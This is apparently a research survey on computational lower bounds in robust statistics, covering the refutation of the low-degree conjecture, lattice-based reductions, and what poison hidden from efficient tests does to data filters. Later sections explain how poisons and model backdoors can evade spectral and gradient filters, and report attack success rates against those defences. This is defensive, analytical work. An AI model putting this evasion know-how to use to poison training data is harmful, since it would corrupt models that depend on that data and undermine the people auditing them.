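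Polynomials of fixed degree can be evaluated in polynomial time, and so can some polynomials of degree about log n, where n is the size of the problem. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* explains why the latter matter. Suppose the eigenvalues of an n × n matrix M lie between −1 and 1 on clean data, and corruption adds one eigenvalue of 1.1. For even p, the trace of M^p is the sum of the p-th powers of the eigenvalues. This is at most n on clean data and at least 1.1^p on corrupted data, so the trace distinguishes the two once 1.1^p exceeds n. For n = 10,000 this requires p = 98, but computing M^98 takes only a few matrix multiplications. Researchers therefore treat the failure of polynomials of degree slightly above log n as a sign that no polynomial-time algorithm works.

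For the hidden-direction problem, a short calculation gives the advantage. Allow polynomials of any degree in each data point, as long as each term involves at most ℓ different points. The largest squared advantage is then

Σⱼ C(N, j) · E[c(v, v′)ʲ], for j from 1 to ℓ,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the N points, and c(v, v′) is the pairwise correlation of the data distributions for two independent random directions. That correlation is at most χ²·|v·v′|ᵏ, and |v·v′| is typically about 1/√d. Ignoring factors that depend on j and k, the j-th term is therefore at most (Nχ²/d^(k/2))ʲ. The sum stays small while N is well below d^(k/2)/χ², which is the sample size that the SQ bound suggests.

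The two bounds agree because they use the same correlations. Brennan and colleagues proved more generally in 2021 that, under reasonable conditions, the standard way of proving SQ hardness also proves low-degree hardness, and that the converse holds under somewhat stricter conditions. SQ and low-degree algorithms are not equivalent, as planted constraint satisfaction showed, but for hidden directions their lower bounds amount to a single piece of evidence for hardness.

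### Hopkins's conjecture

In his 2018 doctoral thesis, Samuel Hopkins stated the link from low-degree tests to all efficient algorithms as a precise conjecture. In the version for graphs, a clean dataset is a graph on n vertices in which a fair coin decides each edge. The corrupted graph may follow any distribution that relabeling the vertices leaves unchanged. Hopkins conjectured that if the advantage stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+c) for some c > 0, then no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish the two kinds of graph once noise has redrawn a fixed fraction of the corrupted graph's edges at random. A stronger version of the conjecture is that if the advantage stays bounded up to degree D, any test that reliably distinguishes them takes time of about n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

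Each condition excludes a known exception. Adding noise rules out Gaussian elimination, which needs exact equations. Without the symmetry under relabelling, the corrupted data could be a random codeword from an error-correcting code. Any small set of its bits looks like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish it from random bits, but a decoding algorithm can detect the codeword even after some noise. Relabelling the vertices prevents this by scrambling the bit positions that the algorithm relies on. The requirement that clean edges be independent excludes some unusual reference distributions.

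Hsieh and colleagues proved the prediction under an even stronger symmetry assumption, that the corrupted distribution stays the same under every rearrangement of its entries. In that case, if low-degree tests fail, every test fails once noise is added, including tests with unlimited time.

### How the conjecture failed

In May 2025, *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* refuted the stronger version with an error-correcting code that can be decoded even after the vertices are relabelled. The corrupted graph encodes the values of a random polynomial over a finite field. Each value takes about log n bits, so noise leaves only a small fraction of the values intact, but list decoding can still recover a short list of candidates that includes the right polynomial. The relabelling hides which roughly log n vertices carry the code, and in what order, so the algorithm tries all possibilities.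 This takes time n^O(log n), slightly more than polynomial. The conjecture predicted nearly exponential time, because the low-degree advantage is exactly zero up to nearly degree n.

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) refuted the remaining, polynomial-time version. In Mao's corrupted graph, every vertex has a hidden string of roughly log n bits. A fixed set of polynomials of degree r, computed modulo 2, turns each string into a longer vector. A random function of two vertices' vectors, linear in each, then determines whether an edge joins them. Mao chooses the strings so that no small set of vectors is linearly dependent, so any set of up to about (log n)^(r−1) edges behaves exactly like independent coin flips, and polynomials up to that degree have no advantage. Setting r = 3 is enough to contradict the conjecture.

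A fast test nevertheless works:

1. Pick a constant multiple of log n vertices as anchors, and √n other vertices.
2. For each of the others, record as bits which anchors it is joined to. Then compute the products of these bits in all groups up to a certain size s.
3. Make these products the columns of a matrix, one column per vertex, and report corruption if the columns are linearly dependent modulo 2.

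In a clean graph, the columns are almost certainly linearly independent. In the corrupted graph, each edge to an anchor is a polynomial of degree at most r in the other vertex's hidden string, so each product is a polynomial of degree at most rs. The space of such polynomials has fewer dimensions than the matrix has columns, so the columns must be linearly dependent.

The test also works under a small fixed rate of noise. Each column depends on only about log n edges, so the noise leaves many columns unchanged, and there are still too many of these to be independent. Changes to the other columns cannot remove a dependence among the unchanged ones. The test takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

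### How close the counterexamples come to robust estimation

The hidden-direction problem loosely meets Hopkins's conditions, because its clean data have independent Gaussian coordinates and its corrupted data have no preferred coordinates or order of points. But these conditions do not guarantee hardness, since both graph counterexamples meet them and have Gaussian versions.

The graph counterexamples use a code, in which a large shared secret ties all the entries together through exact arithmetic in a finite field. The hidden-direction problem has no such code. The corrupted points in robust estimation are independent draws from one distribution and share only a secret direction. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise, but how to state such a condition remains open.

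A counterexample from March 2026 comes closer, because it concerns independent points in space. In *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, a clean point is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random scale, so its length varies widely. In the corrupted data, a small fraction of the points lie at the origin, which might be 1% when d = 10,000. A sample of about 920 points would then contain about 9 at the origin, and a computer can find them by checking lengths. This test still works if an adversary moves every point slightly. Yet polynomials of degree up to a power of d have only a bounded advantage.

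The low-degree method detects unusually large values well but is poor at detecting when too many points lie in a tiny region. A defender should therefore look for dense clusters as well as excess moments. This example does not weaken the lower bounds for Gaussian data, where the hidden structure lies in one direction and the other d − 1 are exactly Gaussian. The paper contrasts its problem with the hidden-direction problem, which researchers still believe is hard.

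| Fast method | What it exploits | Works after noise | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice reduction | exact spacing along v | no | Gaussian points |
| List decoding | a code over a finite field | yes | fair-coin graph |
| Rank test | polynomials modulo 2 | yes | fair-coin graph |
| Largest eigenvalue | a specially designed spectrum | yes | matrix with dependent entries |
| Search for near-zero points | a dense cluster | yes | Gaussian points of random scale |

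The eigenvalue example, also from the May 2025 paper, contradicts the common belief that low-degree polynomials capture all simple spectral methods. The trace calculation above works only when the largest eigenvalue is clearly separated from the rest, and in the designed spectrum it is not.

### Why researchers still use the low-degree method

Defenders of low-degree bounds reply to these refutations that the bounds remain a good guide for natural problems. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* lists dozens of cases in which they agree with the best known algorithms, including planted clique, sparse principal component analysis, community detection and the hidden-direction problem. The survey appeared after the 2025 refutation and still describes the prediction as holding for a broad class of models, though it states that nobody has managed to define the class.

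This record is evidence of hardness, but it compares the low-degree method's predictions only with the best *known* algorithms, so it shows that the method predicts where researchers get stuck. How strongly it suggests that no better algorithm exists depends partly on how thoroughly they have searched. Researchers now also use AI models in this search. Mao, for example, arrived at the final construction through several rounds of discussion with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

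Researchers still use this approach. Yu (2026), in *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs*, studies how to recognise a graph made of many interlinked copies of a small graph after some of its edges have been rewired. Without the rewiring, the small graph's eigenvalues reveal the structure. Yu shows that, after rewiring, a class of polynomial tests of degree up to about log n fails when the small graph is sufficiently well connected. In a version dated two months after Mao's refutation, Yu presents this as further evidence for an earlier hardness conjecture.

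### Is poison noisy enough?

Lattice reduction is the one method in the table that solves the hidden-direction problem itself, with Gaussian clean data. Suppose every value of A is an integer. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* uses the fact that any d + 1 points x₁, x₂, … in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation Σcᵢxᵢ = 0. Taking the inner product with the hidden direction v gives Σcᵢnᵢ = 0, where each nᵢ = v·xᵢ is an unknown integer. The coefficients cᵢ are known real numbers, and this equation almost certainly has only one solution in small integers, up to multiples. The LLL algorithm, which finds short vectors in a lattice, finds that solution in polynomial time. The equations v·xᵢ = nᵢ then determine v.

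*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) independently reached a similar result. Matching moments do not help the adversary here because the method does not compute moments.

However, the method needs very precise data. With 2d points, it tolerates deviations from the exact values of at most about 2^(−d), up to constants in the exponent. Double-precision numbers have 53 binary digits, so in more than about 50 dimensions, rounding alone could exceed this tolerance. The method also needs nearly all the points to follow the pattern, with at most about a 1/d fraction of exceptions.

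Poisoned data in robust Gaussian estimation do not meet these requirements. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the points are clean samples that the adversary left in place. These vary continuously along v, so they would not lie on an exact grid even if the adversary placed its own points on one.

A stricter question is whether the hard distributions would stay hard with added noise. The natural noise for Gaussian data is the smoothing described earlier, which shrinks every point slightly and adds Gaussian noise, here in every coordinate. The earlier example with 5% poison already contains a substantial amount of this noise, because it can be built by smoothing data in which 95% of the points have coordinate exactly 0 along v. Multiplying every point by √0.8 and then adding noise of variance 0.2 to every coordinate makes the clean variance 0.2 along v and keeps it at 1 in every other direction,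 as in the example. With suitably placed outliers, the result is exactly the earlier mixture.

The same operation works for a hidden shift of the mean. It preserves the matched moments and cannot increase the total variation distance from the shifted Gaussian. The only drawback for the adversary is that the shift shrinks by the same factor as the points. If noise makes up 10% of the variance, the adversary loses about 5% of the shift. The adversary can therefore choose a distribution that is noisy in the required sense while giving up little of the shift, which rules out lattice reduction as a defence. Most of the other fast methods in the table tolerate noise, so this does not rule them out.

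### Tests that compare a polynomial with a threshold

The definition of advantage leaves out some very simple tests. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an example with a single number in their 2025 paper on threshold tests. The number is usually exactly 0 in one case and a tiny δ in the other, but in both cases it is occasionally drawn from a standard Gaussian. Checking whether it exceeds δ/2 almost always identifies the right case. Yet no low-degree polynomial has a large advantage, because the occasional Gaussian values dominate the polynomial's variance.

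A polynomial threshold test reports corruption when a polynomial in the data is positive, whatever the polynomial's mean and variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved the first substantial lower bounds for such tests. Suppose A matches an even number m of Gaussian moments and N is below d^((1/4−c)m), for a small constant c. Then, for any threshold test whose degree is at most a small power of d, the probabilities of reporting corruption on clean and corrupted data differ by at most 0.11.

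The proof replaces the clean points with corrupted ones, one at a time, and bounds how much each replacement changes a smoothed version of the test. Because v is random, a low-degree polynomial usually varies slowly along v. The matched moments cancel the leading terms of the change, and the remaining terms are tiny.

The result covers a more natural class of algorithms than low-degree tests, but it is quantitatively weaker. It proves a gap only if its bound exceeds d, the number of samples needed in principle, which requires m to be at least 6. The 5% example and the cubic construction for a mean shift match only three moments, so the theorem proves no gap for them. It applies to the harder versions of robust mean estimation, list-decodable estimation and Gaussian mixtures, in which the adversary matches many moments. It also does not rule out a test with an advantage of up to 0.11, which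 would be useful to someone who can repeat it on fresh data.

The specially chosen A mentioned earlier shows that the exponent m/4 is the best possible without further assumptions on A. This A takes a value of about d^(1/4) with probability about d^(−m/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. That value increases a point's squared length by about √d, which is comparable with the normal variation. Once the logarithmic factors are included, such points stand out, and about d^(m/4) samples are enough to contain one. A computer can find it by measuring the length of every point, without evaluating the polynomial.

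An SQ algorithm could also run this test, by asking how often a point has an unusually large norm. The answer is about d^(−m/4) on corrupted data and almost 0 on clean data, so the tolerance must be about d^(−m/4). The usual conversion from tolerance to samples gives d^(m/2), but detecting an event of probability p takes only about 1/p samples, or d^(m/4) here. The discrepancy therefore comes from the conversion, and sample sizes inferred from SQ bounds can be about the square of the number needed.

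An adversary has no reason to choose this A, because its extreme values make it easy to detect. These values also make its chi-squared divergence from a Gaussian enormous. The paper leaves open whether bounding that divergence would restore the larger exponent.

### Reductions that cover every algorithm

A reduction avoids the disputed link. The main reduction for the hidden-direction problem starts from Learning with Errors, the lattice problem also used in the result on Massart noise. In 2021, Bruna, Regev and colleagues showed that detecting "Gaussian pancakes", thin and evenly spaced layers perpendicular to an unknown direction, is hard if certain worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Each layer is a flattened Gaussian, so learning mixtures of many Gaussians is also hard under the same assumption.

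This hardness result is consistent with the success of lattice reduction. The noise in Learning with Errors becomes the thickness of the layers. The LLL method works when the layers are exponentially thin in d, whereas the hardness result covers layers whose thickness shrinks only as a power of d. The reduction from Learning with Errors thus supports the view that noise makes the hidden-direction problem hard for every algorithm, at least for this choice of A. It does not carry over directly to robust mean estimation, because thin layers are far from any single Gaussian in total variation distance.

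Brennan and Bresler (2020) reduce a variant of planted clique to robust sparse mean estimation. In this variant, which has "secret leakage", the algorithm receives a hint about where the clique may be. For example, it is given a division of the vertices into equal groups, each containing exactly one clique vertex. If such a variant is hard, as they assume, the reduction implies the quadratic sample requirement for robust sparse mean estimation.

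The hint could make the clique easier to find, so the reduction assumes more than the standard planted clique conjecture. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* points out that part of the evidence that the hint does not help is itself a low-degree lower bound. The reduction therefore still depends partly on whether low-degree tests represent all fast algorithms, but for a problem that many more people have studied.

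Planted clique also falls outside Hopkins's conjecture, because redrawing a fixed fraction of the edges destroys the clique. The conjecture therefore never supported the claim that planted clique is hard, and its refutations do not directly affect that claim.

### The assumptions in December 2026

As of mid-2025, no known fast algorithm for planted clique had improved on the √n limit reached in 1998. Work in 2026, including Mosievskiy and Reyzin's, has added SoS lower bounds for related problems.

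On 16 November 2026, Anthropic shared a set of results on lattice cryptography with several cryptographers. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on module lattices, including some structured versions of Learning with Errors, in slightly more than polynomial time. Module lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes cryptography more efficient.

The reductions described here use the unstructured version, in which every coordinate of x is random. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no better classical attack on structured or unstructured ones. Other results in the collection strengthen the theoretical basis of unstructured lattice cryptography. *Answering your questions about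 Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

In *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, Simon (2026) claims an algorithm that, through known reductions, would solve unstructured Learning with Errors on a quantum computer. This is hard to reconcile with CIRG's view that Anthropic's results are meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers. If Simon's algorithm is correct, Learning with Errors could support hardness only for ordinary computers, which would still cover every filter in use today. Even a fast algorithm for Learning with Errors on an ordinary computer would not necessarily solve these estimation problems, but it would remove a reason to believe they are hard.

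The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has little effect on this evidence. The hypothesis was that 3SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. An algorithm that beats this bound may still be far slower than polynomial, so P ≠ NP may still hold, and the hardness results based on small-set expansion need no stronger assumption about running times. The theorem on Massart noise assumes that Learning with Errors takes nearly exponential time. But writing a Learning with Errors problem with a secret of length n as a 3SAT formula takes roughly n² variables. With a modest speed-up for 3SAT, solving that formula would therefore still be slower than using existing lattice algorithms, which take time exponential in n.

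| Result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SQ, low-degree, threshold and SoS lower bounds | none, but each covers only one class of algorithms | proved |
| Quadratic sample size for robust sparse means | planted clique with secret leakage | unproved |
| Hidden Gaussian layers, and halfspaces with Massart noise | unstructured Learning with Errors | unproved, with a disputed quantum attack |
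| Certifying bounded moments | small-set expansion | unproved |

For the error gap in estimating a Gaussian mean and the quadratic sample gap for covariance matrices, the evidence consists of lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms. The case for these two gaps therefore depends most on the disputed link between such bounds and hardness for all efficient algorithms. A new algorithm could close either gap without breaking a cryptographic system or finding a hidden clique.

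## What a poison hidden from every efficient test does to a filter

If the lower bounds hold for every fast algorithm, the consequences for someone who filters a dataset before using it depend on which tests the poison can pass undetected.

### Four ways to escape a test

A filter-specific poison escapes one filter, but some other fast test would find it. *TraceGuard* (2026), a proposal for filtering multimodal training data, describes how such poisons arise. Once a detector relies on a feature of the poison, the attacker adds a constraint that suppresses that feature but keeps the malicious effect.

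A computationally hidden poison escapes every fast test, although a slow one would find it. A sample-limited poison escapes slow tests too, because the dataset is too small to reveal it. A perfectly hidden poison would escape every test even with infinite data, because clean data could follow exactly the same distribution.

A poison that escapes the spectral filter may still be easy for another efficient test to find. In the earlier example, the clean data have variance 0.2 along v, and the adversary uses 5% poison to raise the overall variance to 1. A simpler attack might put half the poison exactly at 4v and half exactly at −4v, with no noise in the other directions. The variance is then about 1 along v and 0.95 in every other direction, which is within the filter's tolerance, so the filter removes nothing. But if d = 10,000, each poisoned point has length 4, while the clean points have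 lengths close to 100, so a test for unusually short points will find all the poison.

The same poison can also change category as the dataset grows. The straight-line construction for a Gaussian mean hides a shift of 0.037 from means and variances when ε = 0.01. For d = 10,000, a rough calculation gives these ranges:

| Number of points | What finds the poison | Category |
|---|---|---|
| below about 2 million | nothing | sample-limited |
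| tens of millions to about 500 million | a slow search, but no known fast test | computationally hidden |
| above about 500 million | a fast test of third moments, but not the spectral filter | filter-specific |

An adversary can hide smaller shifts perfectly. The total variation distance between N(0, 1) and N(δ, 1) is about 0.4δ, so under total-variation contamination with ε = 0.01, the adversary can turn data with mean 0.025v into an exact sample from N(0, I). *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves a similar result for controllers designed from recorded data. Some attacks produce exactly the records that a different system would produce without an attack, so every detector must give the same answer in both cases. Telling the two cases apart requires extra assumptions, such as a long enough stretch of untouched records.

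### Why a fast filter fails

Two kinds of data are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time test can tell them apart with noticeable advantage. Suppose the clean data follow N(δv, I), and the adversary corrupts the dataset so that it is computationally indistinguishable from a pure sample of N(0, I). The defender runs a fast filter, then a fast estimator on the remaining points.

1. A pure sample of N(0, I) is a possible clean dataset, because the true mean might be zero and the adversary might have done nothing. A defence that works must therefore return a mean near zero on it, say within r of zero with probability 99%.
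2. The filter, the estimator and a check of whether the answer has length at most r together make up one fast test.
3. No fast test separates the poisoned data from the pure sample, so the answer also has length at most r on the poisoned data, with probability close to 99%.
4. The true mean is δv, so the error is at least δ − r.

The same reasoning applies to anything else the defender can quickly compute from the dataset, such as the number of points the filter removes or a trained model's score on a held-out part of the same data. If the filter removes 0.1% of a clean sample, it removes about 0.1% of the poisoned one. A defence can do better on the poisoned data only by doing worse on the clean data.

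Each premise matters:

- **Efficiency.** With unlimited time, the defender could compute the Tukey median. The lower bounds establish the premise only for certain classes of fast algorithms.
- **Sample size.** The dataset must have fewer than about d^(k/2) points, where k is the order of the first moment that doesn't match.
- **Ignorance of v.** Someone who knows v can project the data onto it and solve an easy one-dimensional problem.
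- **Ignorance of which points are clean.** Points known to be clean would follow N(0, I) in one case and N(δv, I) in the other, so the two inputs would no longer look alike.
- **A possible mean of zero.** A defender who knew that the true mean had length δ could rule out the pure sample. That would prove the data corrupt but would not reveal v.

### Concealing a signal and planting a false one

The poison in this argument hides a real effect by making the true mean, δv, appear to be zero. In the other hidden-direction examples, the poison hides which coordinates of a sparse mean are nonzero, or that the variance is unusually low in one direction, and the corrupted data again look like pure noise.

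An adversary who wanted to plant a false effect could shift the construction by −δv. The true mean would then be zero, and the average of the data would be about −δv. But this average points along v, the direction the adversary needs to hide. With about d/δ² points, which any estimator needs anyway for an error of order δ, the defender can project the data onto the direction of the average and see that the projection is not Gaussian.

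This protection works only if the defender knows which value means "no effect". If the true mean is some large unknown vector, the average points mostly along that vector, and the adversary can still move the estimate by δ without being detected.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work on backdoors, which let an attacker control a model's behaviour on chosen inputs. A dishonest company that trains a model for a client can sometimes plant a backdoor that no fast test can detect without breaking standard cryptography. The company controls the whole training process, so this result does not show that someone who corrupts 1% of the data could do the same.

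The best fast estimator, which for a Gaussian mean is the spectral filter, has an error guarantee that holds for every dataset with at most a fraction ε of corruption, so it limits the damage whether or not anyone can detect the poison. Against a computationally hidden poison, the filter does no better than the plain average, and both give estimates close to zero. The filter still helps by forcing the adversary to use only subtle poisons.

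More data reduces the damage further, because the adversary has to match more moments. At ε = 0.01, matching a third moment lowers the hidden shift from 0.037 to 0.028. More data can't lower it below 0.025, the shift that can be hidden perfectly, so the adversary gains little from the defender's limited computing time. The adversary gains more in covariance estimation, where the 5% example makes a variance look five times as large as it is.

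### How much trusted data it takes

The argument fails if the defender has a large enough trusted sample, meaning one they know to be clean. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced this setting as the semi-verified model, mainly for datasets in which most points are bad. The defender runs a list-decodable algorithm on the untrusted data, then uses the trusted points to choose among the candidates it returns. Choosing among m candidates takes only about log m trusted points.

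According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, about (log m)/δ² trusted points are enough to choose from a list of m candidates for a Gaussian mean, with a target error of δ. For the earlier list of more than a billion candidates and a target error of ½, that is about 85 points in any dimension, ignoring constants.

If the direction is hidden, a fast algorithm can't produce a short list of candidate directions from the untrusted data, so the candidates are all the directions in a net. Their number is exponential in d, so the formula gives about d/δ² trusted points, or about 13 million for d = 10,000 and a shift of δ = 0.028. That many trusted points would be enough to estimate the mean without any untrusted data.

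A smaller trusted sample can still show the defender that the filter's estimate is wrong, but not in which direction. The defender would subtract the estimate from the trusted points and test whether their mean is then zero. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) points out that about √d/δ² clean points, or about 130,000 here, are enough to tell whether a Gaussian's mean is zero or has length δ.

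Using both samples together may not help much. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, consider data in which each point has its own known probability of corruption. Their estimator ignores all points above some corruption rate and treats the rest alike. A trusted sample then makes a difference only if it has more than about d/ε² points. The squared error their estimator achieves is √d times their lower bound, so a better way to combine the samples might exist.

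One could use the trusted average as a rough guess at v and then refine it with the untrusted data. *A statistical model for tensor PCA* (Montanari and Richard, 2014) analyses this idea in a simpler model, where one observes a moment tensor with Gaussian noise. For a third-order tensor with a signal strength of 2.69, an iterative method that starts from a guess with a correlation of about 0.41 with v reaches a correlation of 0.9. Without a guess, the best fast method in the paper should need a signal strength of about d^(1/4), which is 10 for d = 10,000.

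But a correlation of 0.41 is a very good guess when a random direction has a correlation of about 0.01. The average of the trusted points reaches 0.41 at about 0.2·d/δ² points, so if the model carries over, the untrusted data reduce the trusted sample needed by a factor of only about five. A defender who can guess what the attacker wants to conceal may be able to guess v well without trusted data.

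*Learning multivariate Gaussians with imperfect advice* (2024) shows that a guess at the mean itself can also reduce the amount of clean data required. The guess's total error over all coordinates has to be small, for example because most coordinates are nearly right. An adversary can keep the filter's estimate from being such a guess by spreading v over all coordinates.

Trusted data can be more useful when the signal is sparse. *Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification* (Azar and Nadler, 2024) studies a similar gap in a problem without corrupted data. Two Gaussian classes have means that differ in only s of d coordinates, and a few of the points have labels. Without labels, about s points are enough in principle, but fast methods need about s². A low-degree bound suggests that the gap remains when there are very few labels. With more labels, though still too few to identify the coordinates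 on their own, a fast algorithm can succeed with fewer than s² unlabelled points. It uses the labelled points to discard most coordinates, leaving a number comparable to the number of unlabelled points, and then applies ordinary principal component analysis.

For example, when d = 100,000, s = 100 and the class means are two standard deviations apart, the asymptotic formulas imply that about 1,400 labelled points are needed without unlabelled data, but only about 900 with 1,000 unlabelled points.

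*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) uses some clean data to build a practical test for poison, but leaves open how much clean data such tests need. An argument by Charikar and colleagues gives a lower limit on the amount needed to find a hidden direction under additive contamination. A defender without trusted data can draw points at random and hope they are all clean. With 5% poison, 180 random points are all clean about once in 10,000 tries. If a fast method needed only 180 trusted points, the defender could run it on many random draws and check each direction it returned by projecting fresh data onto it. So if the direction is hard to find without trusted data, it is still hard to find with 180 trusted points. In general, the limit grows as (log d)/ε, where d is the dimension and ε is the fraction of poisoned points.

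In the 5% covariance example with d = 10,000, about 16,000 trusted points are enough on their own for the low-variance direction v to begin to stand out among the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. Far fewer points are needed if they are known to be poisoned, because their variance along v is 16.2 instead of 1. In that case, v begins to stand out after about 43 points, and with 200 the leading eigenvector has a correlation of about 0.4 with v.

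*SAGE* (2026) points out that forensic work and expert inspection usually yield both clean and poisoned examples, while existing defences use only one kind. Investigators would have to recognise this poison by its source, because no single point looks unusual.

### Detecting, identifying and estimating

A defender may want to detect that a dataset is corrupt, identify the corrupted points, or estimate the mean well despite them. When the corruption hides a shift of the mean, a defender who could identify the corrupted points could also estimate the mean, and one who could estimate the mean could also detect the corruption. A filter that removed all the added points would leave data whose average is visibly different from zero, even if the adversary had also deleted clean points, because deletion accounts for only half the shift in the constructions above. A lower bound for detection therefore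 rules out all three.

In other problems, detection can be much easier than estimation. If half the data follow one Gaussian and the other half a distant copy of it, the corruption is obvious, but no amount of data shows which half is real. Detection can also require fewer samples. With d = 10,000 and 1% corruption, a fast algorithm by Canonne and colleagues needs about 10,000 points, ignoring constants and logarithms, to tell whether the true mean is zero or has length 0.1. Estimating the mean to that accuracy takes about a million.

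Detection is easier in principle when the adversary has not seen the clean data. For d = 1 million and the same shift and corruption, a slow test then needs only about 200,000 points, rather than about a million. Canonne and colleagues prove a low-degree lower bound suggesting that fast tests need a million in both cases.

The lower bounds rule out different things, each for its own class of algorithms and range of sample sizes:

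| Lower bound | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Statistical query, low-degree and threshold bounds for a hidden direction | detection, and so also estimation and identification |
| Sum-of-squares bound for a hidden direction | a proof that a given sample contains no such direction |
| Linear sample bound for testing a corrupted Gaussian's mean | detection by any algorithm, however slow |
| Hardness of certifying moments, from small-set expansion | a certificate that the data are well behaved |
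| Hardness of estimation, from the unique version of that hypothesis | accurate estimation for all resilient data |

The linear bound is from the 2017 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues. It covers shifts up to 100 times the corrupted fraction.

A defender can sometimes repair damage without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y without looking for the faulty inputs, the defender picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three calls fails at most 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u is almost always right.

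A similar method removes backdoors from machine learning models by assuming that the true labels are close to a simple function, such as a linear one. It works even against backdoors that no fast test can detect, because the correct output is the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. The method does not carry over to a hidden shift of the mean, because the two datasets that no fast test can tell apart have different correct answers, 0 and δv. A fast estimator that is right about one must be wrong about the other.

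## How far the theory reaches filters on real training data

The lower bounds concern points that are exactly Gaussian in all directions but one. People who filter real training data work with images, emails or source code. They usually worry about backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a coloured pixel or a particular phrase. Even so, several of their filters come directly from robust statistics.

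### What the filters compute

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) applied the idea of the spectral filter to the features a neural network learns.

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. For each class, record the activations of a late layer on every example with that label. These are the example's features.
3. Find the direction in which the features vary most, and score each example by its squared distance from the class average along that direction.
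4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and train a new network on the rest.

One test of filtering used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Adding 250 mislabelled images with a small mark made a network misclassify about 90% of marked test images. In many cases, filtering brought that rate to within 1% of a clean network's. The same calculation failed on raw pixels because the mark's signal was too weak. A network that learns to rely on the mark amplifies this signal, which makes the mislabelled images easier to detect.

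SEVER (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) scores examples by their gradients, meaning the direction and strength with which each example pulls on the model's parameters. It fits a model, removes examples whose gradients lie far out along the direction of greatest variance, and repeats until that variance is small. On a spam dataset with 1% poisoned data, its test error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other outlier filters and 3% without poisoning. The attacker in this test wanted to reduce accuracy, not to plant a backdoor.

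*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addressed a weakness of the 2018 method. Clean features often vary little in the direction that separates them from the poison, so the direction of greatest variance is a different one. With roughly 64 to 256 marked images, the older filter mostly removed clean images, and the backdoor worked better than with no filter. SPECTRE first estimates the mean and covariance of the clean features robustly and rescales the data to give the clean features a variance of about 1 in every direction. Its score combines an example's length with its distance along the leading directions. In one test with 250 poisoned images, scoring by length alone missed 69, scoring by the top direction alone missed 97, and the combined score missed 30.

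### Recent tests

The 2018 score has had mixed results but is still used, for example in *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence that tries to make models unlearn backdoors.

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested the spectral signature filter on models that summarise source code. They ran nine attacks, using three kinds of trigger at three rates (1%, 5% and 10% of the training data). Without a filter, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. With the filter's usual settings, four still succeeded at least 98% of the time. The best of 28 settings reduced one of these from 100% to 4% but left another at 99%.

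The best number of directions depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, the average attack success rate was 11% with filters that used ten or more directions and 98% with those that used three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, filters with fewer directions did slightly better, though by less than the margin of error. Le and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to know the poisoning rate.

On tabular data, *CatBack* (2025) presents an attack that the same filter failed to detect or remove in more than 75% of cases. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that the spectral score fell almost to chance on medical images in one configuration, for reasons that remain unexplained.

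These failures are not evidence of computationally hidden poison, which would escape every fast test. SPECTRE found poison that the older filter missed, and different settings worked for some of the code models.

### Where the assumptions differ

| Filter | What the theory assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | clean and poisoned features each have variance at most σ² in every direction | separates the poison if its mean is at least σ√(6/ε) from the clean mean |
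| SEVER | clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction | parameters at which the average clean gradient is close to zero, within O(σ√ε) |
| SPECTRE | Gaussian features and about d²/ε² examples | an accurate mean and covariance |

Only SPECTRE's guarantee needs Gaussian data, and real datasets are far too small for it. The features in its tests have 4,096 dimensions, so with 5% poison the guarantee requires nearly 7 billion images per class, ignoring constants and logarithms, but each class has 5,000. Hayase and colleagues cite the statistical query (SQ) lower bound for covariance estimation as a reason not to expect a fast method that needs far fewer images. They therefore keep only a few directions before estimating anything. They choose how many with a heuristic, because keeping even 60 can make the method fail completely.

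Slow covariance estimation needs about d samples and fast estimation needs about d², which here means 4,096 and 17 million images per class. A class of 5,000 images is barely above the lower number, so a poison that imitated Gaussian moments might escape even a search with unlimited computation because there are too few images.

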